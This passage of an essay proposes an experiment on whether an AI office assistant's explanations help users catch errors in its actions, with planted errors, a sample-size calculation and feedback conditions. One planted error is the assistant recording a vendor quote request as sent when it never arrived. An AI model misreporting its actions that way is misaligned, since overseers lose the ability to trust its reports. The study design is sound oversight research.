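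Users may also need to find out afterwards whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. Only ten included conditions where participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people got explanations without this feedback, the person and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both, the pair did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

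Feedback could matter because it teaches people what explanations of wrong answers tend to look like. After three laptops arrive with too little memory, a user may learn to check the memory whenever CALO describes a model as "comparable". Without feedback, the user would continue to find that word reassuring.

Berger and colleagues stress that their result is a correlation. None of the studies varied feedback within the same experiment, and only 24 of the 370 measured effects came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. The correlation is a good reason to run an experiment that does vary feedback, but it doesn't yet show whether feedback turns a persuasive explanation into a useful one.

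### A test with planted errors

A test of an office assistant should compare at least these versions:

| Version | What the user sees about a laptop order |
| --- | --- |
| Status only | "Ready to order: Model X, $1,450." |
| Reasons | The same, plus the goal and the conditions behind the choice |
| Evidence | The same reasons, with the relevant lines of the vendor's page beside them |
| Empty explanation | "I compared the available options carefully and chose the most suitable one." |

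The empty explanation would fit any order, right or wrong. If it raises acceptance as much as the real reasons do, the real reasons probably work by persuasion.

Each participant would use one version for four weeks and review 100 actions. The researchers would plant eight errors among them. Participants could detect five from the evidence, such as a laptop with less memory than the user requested. The evidence couldn't reveal the other three, such as a quote request that the assistant recorded as sent but that never reached the vendor. An explanation might help users find the first five and make them overlook the other three, so the researchers should report the two results separately.

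Eight errors in 100 actions may still be more than a good assistant would make, but with a much lower rate, the test would need a great many participants or take months. The researchers should also have two people check all the other actions, because the assistant will make some mistakes of its own.

Suppose users with the status-only version catch 30% of the five visible errors, and the researchers want to be able to detect an improvement to 50% with the evidence version. For the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of error encounters they need in each group is roughly

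n = 7.84 × [0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5] / (0.5 − 0.3)² = 90

This formula treats every encounter as independent, but a careless person will tend to miss several errors. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.3, the researchers have to multiply n by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, which gives 198 encounters per version. At five encounters per person, the study needs 40 people per version and 160 in total.

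Half the people in each group should find out the next day which of their decisions were right. This would test Berger and colleagues' idea directly, although detecting how feedback interacts with each version would take more than 160 people.

Researchers should spread the errors over all four weeks, with at least two in the last. Berger and colleagues found that the typical study had a single session and about 30 trials, which is too short to reveal a decline like the one Anthropic's testers showed after 50 requests. Trust can also rise and fall again, so participants should rate a sample of actions every week.

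Some of the actions must be impossible to undo. When Pochampally and colleagues' students objected to an agent's email, they were reacting to something that was both irreversible and visible to another person. A new test can separate these:

| | Only the user sees it | Other people see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user can undo it | Rename a file | Add an event to a shared calendar |
| The user can't undo it | Permanently delete a file | Email a vendor |

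As in a repeat of the CALO interviews, the software should actually carry out correct actions but not planted errors. If a participant approves a planted error, the software should log the approval and hold the action back, much as Anthropic's vendor changed only the text of a request. Participants should agree in advance that the software may hold back some actions, without knowing which. For irreversible actions, only errors that participants catch before approval should count as caught.

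After the four weeks, the researchers could show participants new requests and ask what the assistant would do. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for DARPA's later program on explainable AI, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) consider such prediction tasks promising for studying how people understand a system. They also recommend evaluating the person and the machine together. The researchers should therefore record the total time spent reading, checking and repairing mistakes, because an explanation that helps someone catch one more $30 error isn't worth five hours of reading.

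The researchers should define success before the test. A sensible standard is that people catch more of the visible errors with the evidence version than with the status-only version, without missing more of the hidden ones or rejecting more correct actions. If the evidence version increases trust ratings and acceptance but fails this standard, the builder shouldn't use it to persuade people to approve purchases.
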